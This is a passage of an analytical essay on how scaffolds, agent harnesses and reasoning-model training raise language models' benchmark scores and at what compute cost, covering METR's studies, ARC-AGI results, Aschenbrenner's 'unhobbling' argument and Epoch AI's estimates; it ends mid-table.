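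Kinniment and colleagues cautioned against taking this as proof that GPT-4 was harmless. They wrote that their results described four particular agents and did not set an upper limit on the models' capabilities. They expected that fine-tuning could produce substantially more competent agents, even if it was done for another purpose.

METR (2024) measured the separate contributions of further training and better scaffolds on 195 tasks, which included programming, repairing servers and answering questions that required research. It first compared versions of GPT-4 using the same very simple scaffold, then kept the model fixed and improved the scaffold.

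| GPT-4 version | Scaffold | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | Simple loop | 5% (± 2) |
| June 2023 release | Simple loop | 30% (± 6) |
| June 2023 release | More tools, and a choice among eight proposed actions at every step | 38% (± 6) |

OpenAI's training after pretraining added about 25 points, roughly as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best scaffold. METR's own work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant, even though that work included training a second model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the actions.

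AutoGPT and an agent built with LangChain both did worse than the simple loop with the same model. METR concluded that small differences in prompts or scaffolding can easily make an agent worse by accident. METR also wanted to test stronger designs such as LATS, the agent with a CEG above 10 in the survey by Davidson and colleagues. However, LATS depends on submitting several attempts and getting feedback on each, which METR's tasks did not allow. Many real tasks don't allow it either, so the survey's figure probably overstates how much LATS would help with them.

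These results weaken the case that clever software can get much more out of a finished model. But they support the broader argument that cheap post-training enhancements can produce large gains, provided OpenAI's fine-tuning was as cheap as it had been for InstructGPT. That fine-tuning was also a post-training enhancement, and it multiplied the success rate by six. OpenAI may have captured most of the easy gains before anyone else could try.

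Both numbers are rough. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, which might have scored more than 5% with more work. The testers could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and they left out several obvious techniques, so better scaffolds might have added more than 8 points. METR still expected that there was substantial room for improvement.

### Old techniques in new models

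A technique can also lose its value because developers build it into the next model. Chain of thought is the clearest case, since o1 writes it unprompted. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, expects the best ideas from scaffolds to end up inside models too.

Scores on its older benchmarks fit this expectation. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists a scaffold that generates written instructions for each puzzle and gradually improves them. With xAI's Grok-4, the scaffold scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2. About a year later, Anthropic's Claude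 Opus 5 scored 97.5% and 90.4% when the foundation tested the model itself, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

This shows that newer models overtook the scaffold, but not that they learned its method. Opus 5 may solve the puzzles through a similar process of trial and revision in its chain of thought, or it may just be better at seeing the rule. If it does use a similar process, the scaffold was an early, clumsy version of something that training later did well. Either way, months spent refining the scaffold would have had little lasting value.

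Prompts may still be useful for setting how much a model reasons, even when it no longer needs a reminder to reason. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, recommends telling reasoning models to "think hard", because some of them otherwise set the amount of reasoning themselves, with less consistent results. The guide also warns that prompts like "Let's think step by step", which ask for steps a reasoning model writes out anyway, can hurt these models on some tasks. It cites a loss of up to 36.3%, but that figure compares o1-preview with GPT-4o, so it mixes the effect of the prompt with the difference between the two models.

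Asking a model to reason can also lower its score for causes unrelated to how well it reasons. In a test of spatial reasoning, *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026) found that, at one level of difficulty, a reasoning prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7% and lowered a small Qwen model's by 15.6 points. At another level, the prompt made 11 of 13 models fail more often to give their answer in the required format. Mistral-7B's share of correctly formatted answers fell from 70.4% to 7.3%, probably because the reasoning used up the limited space for the answer. Several of these models had no special training in reasoning, so the test is better evidence about prompts in general than about reasoning models.

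### Simple and elaborate scaffolds

By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI sold elaborate programming scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex, optimised for their own models. METR (2026) compared these with its own general scaffolds by measuring each agent's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, at which the agent succeeds on half of its attempts.

Neither Claude Code nor Codex was clearly better than the scaffold METR compared it with. When METR repeatedly resampled its results to see how much they depended on chance, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with a simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens hardly changed its result. METR pointed out that people normally correct the agent as it works, whereas the agents in the test worked alone.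 The products could therefore be much more useful to programmers than they were in the test.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, also found small differences in success. They ran two models in three public scaffolds on 50 programming tasks, and each model's success rate varied by at most 8 percentage points across scaffolds. But one scaffold could use up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another, so the choice of scaffold may greatly affect cost.

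In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found much larger differences on a test of general assistant work, such as searching the web and reading files. He gave five models 139 questions and compared a simple loop with two scaffolds that made the model plan first. On the harder questions, the best scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 beat the worst by 28 points, the largest gap in the experiment, although he had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. The gap for GPT-5.5 was only 6 points.

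The 28-point figure leaves out runs that failed because of a software defect, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as wrong answers. The simple loop also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of its poor showing. Most importantly, Starace had switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, and a scaffold that makes a model plan may help much less when the model would have planned anyway. His results show that better models don't automatically make scaffolds irrelevant, but they can't show how much scaffolds add to a model that is reasoning normally.

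### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

The gap was even larger on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's third benchmark. The benchmark consists of simple games with no instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve all of the games, but every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness, the scaffold that connects a model to the games, was partly responsible for GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol could see only its past moves and some short notes, and had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One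 keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, while the Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own way of managing the model's memory. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for both. Costs are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

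| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra did better and cost less with the adapter and no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning effort. Unlike voting or tree search, the adapter saved money, because the model did not have to repeat its work.

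Oddly, the no-reasoning setting beat the low-effort setting by almost 18 points in the Standard harness. This may be because a model without private reasoning puts more of its thinking into its visible notes, which that harness preserves. ARC Prize does not say whether this happened.

The adapter contained no hints about any particular game, so the gap is good evidence that the Standard harness greatly understated how well Astra could play them. Whether this ability was latent depends on what counts as ordinary use. OpenAI already keeps reasoning and uses compaction in ChatGPT and Codex, so mainly people with a more generic setup, including the testers, missed the ability. ARC Prize still has reason to keep the Standard harness, because it lets people compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the foundation thinks a truly general AI should manage with the notes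 it chooses to keep.

Scores also depend on how many moves Astra took, so the gap is not the share of games it could not win. At launch, The Decoder reported, the score for a level was the human number of moves divided by the model's, squared and capped at 100%. A model that completed every level but took 26% more moves than the human baseline would score about 63%. Some of the missing points in the Standard harness may therefore reflect wasted moves, as one would expect from a model that keeps forgetting what it has learned.

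A better harness did not make up for a weaker model. Even with both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games. In the Standard harness, it scored 7.8% on the main test, 55 points below Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared that 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, and so credited the new model with the whole difference when part of it came from the new harness.

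A high score achieved with a harness designed for a particular game is much weaker evidence of a model's ability, because the harness's designers may have done some of the thinking. In an experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The adapter worked across the whole benchmark, but the benchmark covers a narrow range of tasks. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and they take many moves, so memory matters a lot. The adapter would have little to preserve on a test where each question fits into one prompt.

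Astra could also do some of the designers' work itself. In another harness, which let it run code, it built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict the patrols, and finally check its predictions against what it saw. In 2023, people had to write most of the software around an agent. A model that can write this software itself may need little more from a scaffold than a place to run code and a reliable memory.

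## What did the “unhobbling” argument of June 2024 claim?

Three months before OpenAI released o1, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, argued in *Situational Awareness* that language models were held back from using abilities they already had, much as a hobbled horse can't run because its legs are loosely tied together. He used "unhobbling" for anything that eased these limits, including prompts, scaffolds and developers' own fine-tuning.

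Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. His essay is mostly about security, politics and the control of such systems, and about nine of its roughly 165 pages cover unhobbling. He wrote that he relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip.

### Three sources of progress

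Aschenbrenner claimed it was "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher. He based this claim on counting orders of magnitude in three sources of progress. The first is training compute, which had been growing about threefold a year. The second is algorithmic efficiency, meaning methods that produce an equally good base model with less compute, and he put this at about threefold a year too. The third is unhobbling, which lets people use abilities the base model already has.

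| Source | From GPT-2 to GPT-4 | From GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 3,000 to 10,000 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 10 to 100 times | 10 to 1,000 times |
| Unhobbling | from base model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

His best guess for the first two rows together was a further factor of about 100,000. He gave no number for the third row, unhobbling, which he called the hardest of the three to quantify. He says little about why, but the table suggests that it's because training compute is a good measure of how well a model does a given kind of task, whereas an agent attempts tasks that a chatbot can't attempt at all. Davidson and colleagues had met the same problem and gave no compute-equivalent gain for many scaffolds. Aschenbrenner still judged the gains from unhobbling to be at least roughly as large as those from the other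 two sources.

Aschenbrenner's examples of unhobbling were reinforcement learning from human feedback, chain of thought, scaffolds, tools, longer context and later improvements in fine-tuning. Context, the amount of text a model can take in at once, had grown from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to over a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The longer context came with new models and didn't improve GPT-3 itself, so "unhobbling" covers more than "post-training enhancement" does. Aschenbrenner said only that unhobbling *often* takes a fraction of pretraining compute, and he set no upper limit.

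He cited the survey by Davidson and colleagues for the size of the gains, and summarised its findings as typical gains of 5 to 30 times on many benchmarks. This is a fair summary of their main results, but it omits their recalculation for chain of thought, which gave a factor of 2 or less on most tests.

He also reported that agents built on the same GPT-4 base model had gone from completing 5% of METR's tasks to 20% with the version OpenAI first released, and then to nearly 40% with better fine-tuning, tools and scaffolding. The numbers are accurate, but the last increase combines the effects of OpenAI's training with those of METR's tools and scaffolding, which METR had tried to separate. OpenAI's training probably accounts for more of that increase. METR also warned in its guide to such tests that it might have chosen tasks whose difficulty suited the best GPT-4 agents too well, which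 would exaggerate the effect of enhancements.

Another of his examples is harder to check. GPT-4's score on MATH had risen from about 50% to 72% since its release, and Aschenbrenner attributed the rise to post-training, relying on the word of John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The later version was presumably GPT-4 Turbo, which METR had left out of its study because it probably had a different base model. If it did, nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much of the improvement came from post-training.

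### From minutes of thought to months

The essay's passage most directly relevant to reasoning models describes what Aschenbrenner called the "test-time compute overhang". This is the gap between the small amount of test-time compute (also called inference compute) that a model could use well and the large amount that people could afford to give it.

He asked readers to think of each token as a word of inner monologue. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week, a week's thinking comes to 240,000 tokens. He then compared this with what a model could do:

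| Tokens spent on one problem | Comparable human effort | Increase over GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hundreds | a few minutes | none |
| Thousands | half an hour | 10 times |
| Tens of thousands | half a working day | 100 times |
| Hundreds of thousands | a working week | 1,000 times |
| Millions | several months | 10,000 times |

He placed GPT-4 in the first row. He thought it could use only hundreds of tokens coherently in a chain of thought before it got stuck or went off course, although it could produce more text than that. He cites no measurement for this figure, but it agrees with what METR's testers saw in 2023, when agents made sensible plans and then failed to recover from their mistakes.

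Aschenbrenner estimated how much a model might gain from working for several months instead of a few minutes by using a trade-off between training and search measured in the board game Hex. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, using AlphaZero's method of learning from games against itself. He saved copies at many stages of training and varied how many positions they searched before each move. On the largest board, nine cells by nine, a program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

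Aschenbrenner used this result in the other direction, so that 15 times as much thinking replaces ten times as much training. Fifteen is about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Going from hundreds of tokens to millions is an increase of four orders of magnitude, which gives:

equivalent increase in training compute = 10^(4 / 1.2) ≈ 2,200

He rounded this down to 1,000 times and compared it to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By the estimates he cites, raw training compute grew only about 30- to 130-fold between those two models. The comparison therefore holds only if one also counts better algorithms, which he guessed had contributed about as much as the added compute.

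The exchange rate may not apply to this calculation. Jones tested searches of between one and 512 positions, so a given network's search grew at most 512-fold, against the 10,000-fold increase that Aschenbrenner wanted to convert. The curves for individual networks also flattened as the search grew. All of the networks had been trained with a search of 64 positions, carried out by a program that reliably kept track of the search. GPT-4 had no such program and had not been trained to use a long monologue. Villalobos and Atkinson had looked at language models as well as Hex, and the most they expected from known techniques on tasks where answers are hard to check was 1,000-fold.

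Aschenbrenner presented the figure as rough and wrote that the gain "might" be this large "if a similar relationship held".

### What the models lacked

Aschenbrenner thought models lacked a few skills that people use on long projects, such as noticing mistakes, planning and trying another approach when the first fails. He compared this to the difference between driving on a familiar road with little thought and pausing a conversation to work out an unfamiliar junction.

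He named reinforcement learning (RL) as a possible means, writing that perhaps "a small amount of RL helps a model learn to error correct". He argued that the model already had most of the raw capabilities and needed only to learn a few extra skills to put them together.

In a footnote to the same passage, he explains that models lacked these skills because pretraining gave them hardly any examples. The internet contains very little text in which somebody records every thought during a month's work on a problem. He concludes that unlocking the capability "will require a new kind of training". The sentence and the footnote are compatible, since a new kind of training can be brief and cheap, but they suggest different sources for the ability. If pretraining supplied no examples, at least part of the skill has to come from the new training.

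He described what that training might look like while discussing a different problem, that developers were running out of internet text for pretraining. He suggested that models might learn more from less text if they studied as people do. A student with a hard mathematics textbook reads slowly, tries the exercises, gets some wrong, receives feedback and tries again. He also pointed to AlphaGo, a Go program that first imitated expert games and then became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. He considered finding an equivalent of that second stage for language models a key research problem. He didn't say how the models' attempts would be scored or how much compute the training would take.

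Aschenbrenner was confident that a little training would be enough because he had a high opinion of pretraining. According to the blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, when Aschenbrenner explained in an interview why we should expect models to manage extended thinking, he said that "pretraining is magical" because it lets a model learn rich representations. This is the most optimistic form of the argument for latent capability. It makes it plausible that the final stage of training will be short, but can't prove it.

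### Straight lines and steps

Aschenbrenner expected the first two sources of progress to continue their past trends. He wrote repeatedly of straight lines on a graph, and his forecast for 2027 extends them. But he expected unhobbling to cause "step-changes in usefulness". If models learned to work for months instead of minutes, he expected an "insane jump in capability", and he allowed that this one change might be a paradigm shift that brought his date forward.

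However, his table of tokens is also compatible with gradual progress. A model might move down it one row at a time over several years, and each row would then look like an ordinary improvement. Whether progress is gradual or sudden depends on how quickly training extends the useful length of a chain of thought, which he did not estimate.

He expected three changes by 2027. Models would learn the background of a job, as a new employee does, probably by reading a company's documents in a very long context. They would think for much longer. They would also use a computer as a person does, with email, video calls and ordinary software. Together, these changes would produce a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that could take on a project and deliver the finished work weeks later. He thought this would probably need a somewhat better base model than GPT-4, though possibly not a much better one.

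Aschenbrenner argued that AI's economic effect might be more sudden than the technical progress behind it. Businesses have to rearrange their work to get much out of an imperfect model, an effort he called "schlep", borrowing Cotra's word. By the time a company had built software around one model, an AI remote worker that needed no such software might be available. Many firms would then skip the models in between, and the economic value of AI would rise in a "somewhat discontinuous" way, which he compared to a sonic boom. Cotra had expected the same schlep to make models gradually more useful. The two forecasts differ mainly in whether companies do this work faster than models improve.

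### Can anything count against it?

The argument is hard to refute because the category of "unhobbling" is so broad. It includes a prompt, a web browser, human ratings and a new model with a longer context. A supporter can count almost any improvement after pretraining as unhobbling, and can explain a lack of improvement by saying that the models are still hobbled.

Aschenbrenner's argument can be checked because he named specific limits in advance. He wrote in June 2024 that models had no long-term memory, couldn't use a computer, mostly didn't think before they spoke, and couldn't go away for a day to work on a problem. If unhobbling didn't go as far as he hoped, he wrote, the world would be "stuck with merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers". He gave himself until the end of 2027 and acknowledged that the supply of such improvements was probably finite.

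This answers the objection that the forecast has no content. It gives less support to the explanation behind the forecast, because new training might add the ability to work for a day, and the forecast would then come true even though the base model never had that ability. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) credits the essay with predicting reasoning models before they existed, and quotes its question about what a model could do with millions of tokens. Dubach says that Aschenbrenner inferred this from research on AlphaGo, but the exchange rate comes from Hex. Dubach's verdict is also about longer thinking, and not about whether "a small amount" of reinforcement learning was enough, which matters more for the claim that the gains were cheap.

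Reliability over long tasks is a more technical difficulty. If a model has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in every 100 tokens, it will get through 300 tokens about 97% of the time. But a million tokens contain 10,000 stretches of 100, and the chance of getting through all of them is 0.99^10,000, which is practically zero. On these numbers, giving the model more time is useless. The evidence available in 2024 was also discouraging, since Huang and colleagues had found that models asked to review their own reasoning often made their answers worse.

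The same arithmetic shows why Aschenbrenner put so much weight on error correction. If the model learned to catch and repair 99% of its fatal mistakes, the risk per stretch would fall to 0.01%, and its chance of finishing the million tokens would rise to about 37%. A seemingly modest skill could therefore let the model think usefully for much longer. He could add that pretraining text contains many examples of people spotting errors in short passages, so the parts of the skill are already there even if nobody has written down a month of such reasoning. This is a reason to expect that training would work, but GPT-4 had not shown the skill.

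### Kannegieter's criticism

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, made a more basic objection to the argument. He denied that language models could reason at all, which would leave little ability for unhobbling to unlock. Lawfare, a legal and security site, published the article on 2 August 2024, about six weeks before o1. Giving a model a web browser doesn't enable it to judge which pages to trust. Chain of thought helps only if the model picks the right intermediate questions and answers each one correctly, and he thought both required common sense that models lacked.

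He offered several kinds of evidence. GPT-4 got fewer than 10% of arithmetic problems right once the numbers had five digits. Models that had learned that A is B often couldn't produce the reverse, that B is A. The best score on the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, then called ARC, was 43%, while people averaged 84%.

Aschenbrenner would reply to the arithmetic with the example that opens his discussion of unhobbling. A person who had to give the first answer that came to mind would also fail at hard mathematics, and nobody would conclude that the person couldn't reason. That reply works less well for the reversed facts, which look more like something the model had failed to learn. Claude Opus 5 has since come close to a perfect score on ARC, so the low score in 2024 did not mark a permanent limit of language models. The improvement could still have required new abilities, and Kannegieter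 had said that none of the obstacles was inherently unsolvable but that they would need new tools and more time.

He also complained that the case for unhobbling was all "could" and "seems possible". Some of his evidence is misplaced, because the "intuition pump" he objects to and the student with study partners come from the discussion of scarce training data. But the complaint is also fair of the passage on thinking time, where the crucial sentence begins with "perhaps".

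Kannegieter's most useful point, about AlphaGo, is that the speaker in a talk Aschenbrenner cites had warned that most language tasks lack a "reward criterion". Every game of Go has a winner, so a program can learn from millions of games without a human judge. Aschenbrenner comes closest to answering this objection with his example of a student who gets feedback on practice problems. Such feedback would work for mathematics with known answers or code that a computer can run. But his remote worker would also have to write reports, deal with colleagues and choose which problems to pursue, and he doesn't explain who or what would assess that work.

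## How large and how cheap was the gain from reasoning models?

The most striking gains in OpenAI's announcement of o1 on 12 September 2024 were in mathematics, where a program can check answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o on several tests, including the AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematics students in the United States, and GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology. The table includes o1-preview, the early version released that day.

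| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024, one answer | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, majority vote over 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH, one answer | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, one answer | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, majority vote over 64 answers | 56.1% | 78.3% | 78.0% |

OpenAI also had o1 write 1,000 answers to each AIME problem and chose among them with a learned scoring function similar to the verifiers of 2021. This raised the score to 93%. Voting and verifiers therefore still helped a model that had learned to reason.

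Voting did much less for GPT-4o. With 64 attempts at each AIME problem, it gained about 4 points, while o1 scored 65 points higher than GPT-4o when each gave a single answer. Voting works only if the model reaches the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, and GPT-4o presumably didn't on most of these problems. Sampling GPT-4o more often could not have brought it to o1's level. But the announcement doesn't give the length of o1's answers, so it is unclear how the compute for one compares with that for 64 of GPT-4o's.

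### A factor of about ten

In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) converted such gains into a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating training compute to score for the ordinary models in one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score and divided it by the training compute of the ordinary model from which the reasoning model probably came.

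Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute triples the odds of a right answer. A model that scores 50% has odds of 1 to 1. It would need ten times the compute to score 75% (3 to 1), 100 times to score 90% (9 to 1) and 1,000 times to score 96% (27 to 1). If its reasoning version scores 90%, the CEG is 100. Unlike a straight line, this curve never rises above 100%. But near the top, where o1's 94.8% on MATH falls, a difference of six points changes the CEG by a factor of ten.

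On GPQA Diamond, o1 at its highest reasoning setting had a CEG of about 9 relative to GPT-4o. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation for the hardest problems in MATH and for OTIS Mock AIME. They also tested other OpenAI reasoning models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The CEGs were between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of around 10.

The choice of pairs is partly guesswork. OpenAI may have built o3, its next large reasoning model, on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. If so, some of the gain attributed to reasoning came from the better base model. Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the Claude comparison assumes that it is the older model with some reasoning training. For most other developers, Ho and Berg had too little data to fit a curve.

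Another error probably makes the CEG too low. Newer models in a family usually benefit from better training methods as well as more compute. The curve is fitted as if compute caused the whole improvement, so it rises too steeply and underestimates how much compute an ordinary model would need to catch up.

*Scale or Reason?* (2025) ran a controlled experiment, which avoids having to guess which models to pair. It trained models of several sizes on either ordinary answers or written reasoning, and compared the results at equal size and at equal compute. On open-ended mathematics problems, a reasoning model with 3 billion parameters beat an ordinary one with 14 billion. These models learned by copying examples, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning for o1, so the result supports the value of written reasoning more than it supports any particular figure for o1.

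A CEG of 10 is not unusual for a post-training enhancement. Ho and Berg judged reasoning to be comparable to many earlier enhancements, though perhaps useful for more kinds of tasks.

The comparison probably understates the gain from reasoning models. Many of the older figures measured a technique on its best test, against a large model that its developers had trained poorly. GPT-4o was a stronger baseline because OpenAI had already fine-tuned it to follow instructions, and it usually writes out some steps when given a mathematics problem. The factor of 10 therefore comes on top of several earlier enhancements. However, Ho and Berg calculated CEGs only for mathematics and science, where reasoning models do especially well.

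### Where reasoning helped less

Ho and Berg compared the average scores of reasoning and ordinary models on every test in Epoch's collection that had results for both. Reasoning models did essentially no better on about one test in ten, but scored more than five percentage points higher on most of the others.

The tests with little or no gain include GeoBench, in which a model guesses where someone took a photograph, and a test of creative fiction. Ho and Berg suggest that developers find it hard to train for such tasks. A program can't check a short story the way it can check the answer to a mathematics problem. This explanation doesn't fit every case, since several reasoning models beat GPT-4.5, a large ordinary model known for good writing, on AidanBench, a test of creative answers to open-ended questions.

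The gains were uneven within science too. According to OpenAI, o1 scored 33 points more than GPT-4o on the physics questions in GPQA Diamond, 25 more on chemistry and only 8 more on biology. Perhaps the biology questions depend more on knowing facts, which a model can't work out by thinking longer. When people compared answers without knowing which model wrote them, they strongly preferred o1-preview for programming, data analysis and mathematics, but not for some writing tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* contrasts o1's impressive mathematics scores with its modest results on the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI.

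The share of real tasks that reasoning fails to improve is probably higher than one in ten. Benchmark designers like questions with definite answers because they are easy to mark, which also makes them easy to train on. Still, many of the older techniques helped with only a narrow set of tasks.

### What the training cost

Ho and Berg thought that developers had most likely used less than 20% more compute to train the early reasoning models than ordinary ones. OpenAI has not published its figures for o1, so much of the evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with scores similar to o1's. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimates that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, roughly 20% of the cost of pretraining its base model. The model generated about 2 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning.

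Other developers used far less compute. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored comparably to o1 after a reinforcement-learning stage that used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the share was less than 0.01%. But both companies had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning written by other reasoning models, so these figures show how little compute a developer needed to copy the technique once somebody else had made it work.

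Llama-Nemotron's reinforcement learning is well under the 10% limit that Lifland and colleagues set for the one-time cost of an enhancement. R1's share is about double both that limit and the share for Minerva, which was the most expensive to train of the main techniques in the 2023 survey. By the standards of the earlier literature, then, the first reasoning models were near the upper limit of what counted as cheap, or slightly above it.

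These estimates cover only the final training run, not the experiments that led to it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Nobody outside the company knows how much of this was spent on working out how to train models to reason.

### What each answer costs

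Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Turning it on multiplies the number by another 10 to 20, according to Ho and Berg. In a November 2025 paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, University of Oxford researcher Toby Ord estimates that the first reasoning models cost about 1.01 times as much to train in total as their base models, but about 30 times as much to use at full strength.

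Using thirty times the inference compute to get a gain equivalent to ten times the training compute is an ordinary tradeoff, well within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 for most language tasks.

Whether this is cheap depends on how many questions people ask. A developer who wants the same improvement could instead train a larger model with ten times the compute. By the usual rule of thumb, that model would have about 3.2 times as many parameters, so each token would take 3.2 times as much compute. Let the original model's pretraining cost 1 unit, and let u be the cost of answering all its users' questions at the original length. If reasoning training adds 20%, the totals are:

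larger model: 10 + 3.2u

reasoning model: 1.2 + 30u

The two models use equal amounts of compute when u is about 0.33. Below that, the reasoning model uses less. A laboratory that asks a few thousand difficult questions is far below that point and gets the improvement for almost no extra compute. A company whose users' questions take as much compute as pretraining did (u = 1) would need 31.2 units of compute with the reasoning model and 13.2 with the larger one.

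Ord writes that the leading developers already spend more on running their models than they did on training them, so for a popular product the larger model looks cheaper. But companies can save long reasoning for the questions that need it. If only one question in 20 gets 30 times the usual compute, the average cost per answer rises to about 2.5 times the usual cost, rather than 30 times.

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 publicly available models on mathematics and science, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. Of the models counted this way, 97% spent more compute on wrong answers than on right ones. They often repeated the same reasoning or pursued a mistaken idea instead of stopping. Beyond a certain amount of compute, which was higher for harder tests, more thinking hardly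 improved the scores.

### Training or longer thinking

The cost of the improvement depends on how much of it came from the training itself and how much from the longer answers, because developers pay for training once but for tokens every time the model answers.

Ho and Berg used Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it can run with or without extended thinking. They treated the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as the effect of training. They then measured the whole change, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, and divided its CEG by that of the training step to get the effect of longer thinking. For example, if the whole change has a CEG of 10 and the training step a CEG of 3.2, longer thinking contributes 10 / 3.2, or about 3.1. They found that training and longer thinking contributed roughly equally.

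However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers are longer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's even without extended thinking, and this method counts the effect of that extra length as part of the effect of training. Ord separates the two effects by comparing the models at the same length. He plots Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale, and gets nearly a straight line. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is slightly below that line. The gap is the effect of training at a fixed length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

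| Test | Gain at the same length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The two calculations also use different units. Ord measures the gain in percentage points, while Ho and Berg measure it in multiples of training compute, so an equal split in one unit may not be equal in the other. But Ord treats length more carefully, and his conclusion that longer answers account for most of the gain seems right for these tests. Both calculations assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was developed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If Anthropic also made other improvements, reasoning training accounts for an even smaller share of the gain.

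Neither calculation shows that longer answers would have helped without the training. GPT-4o gained only about 4 points on the AIME from 64 attempts, and Huang and colleagues had found that GPT-4 often got worse when asked to review its reasoning. Ord says that the training enabled the model to use much longer chains of thought. So the training was necessary for nearly all of the gain, even though most of the gain appears only when someone pays for the extra tokens.

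### Reinforcement learning catches up with pretraining

The first reasoning models were cheap to train partly because developers had spent so little on this stage before. Until about September 2024, most language models took roughly 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything afterwards, according to Epoch AI. At that level, a developer can use ten times as much reinforcement learning without much effect on the total. The saving disappears as the share grows:

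| Reinforcement learning, as a multiple of pretraining | Total training compute | Total after ten times more reinforcement learning | Increase in the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
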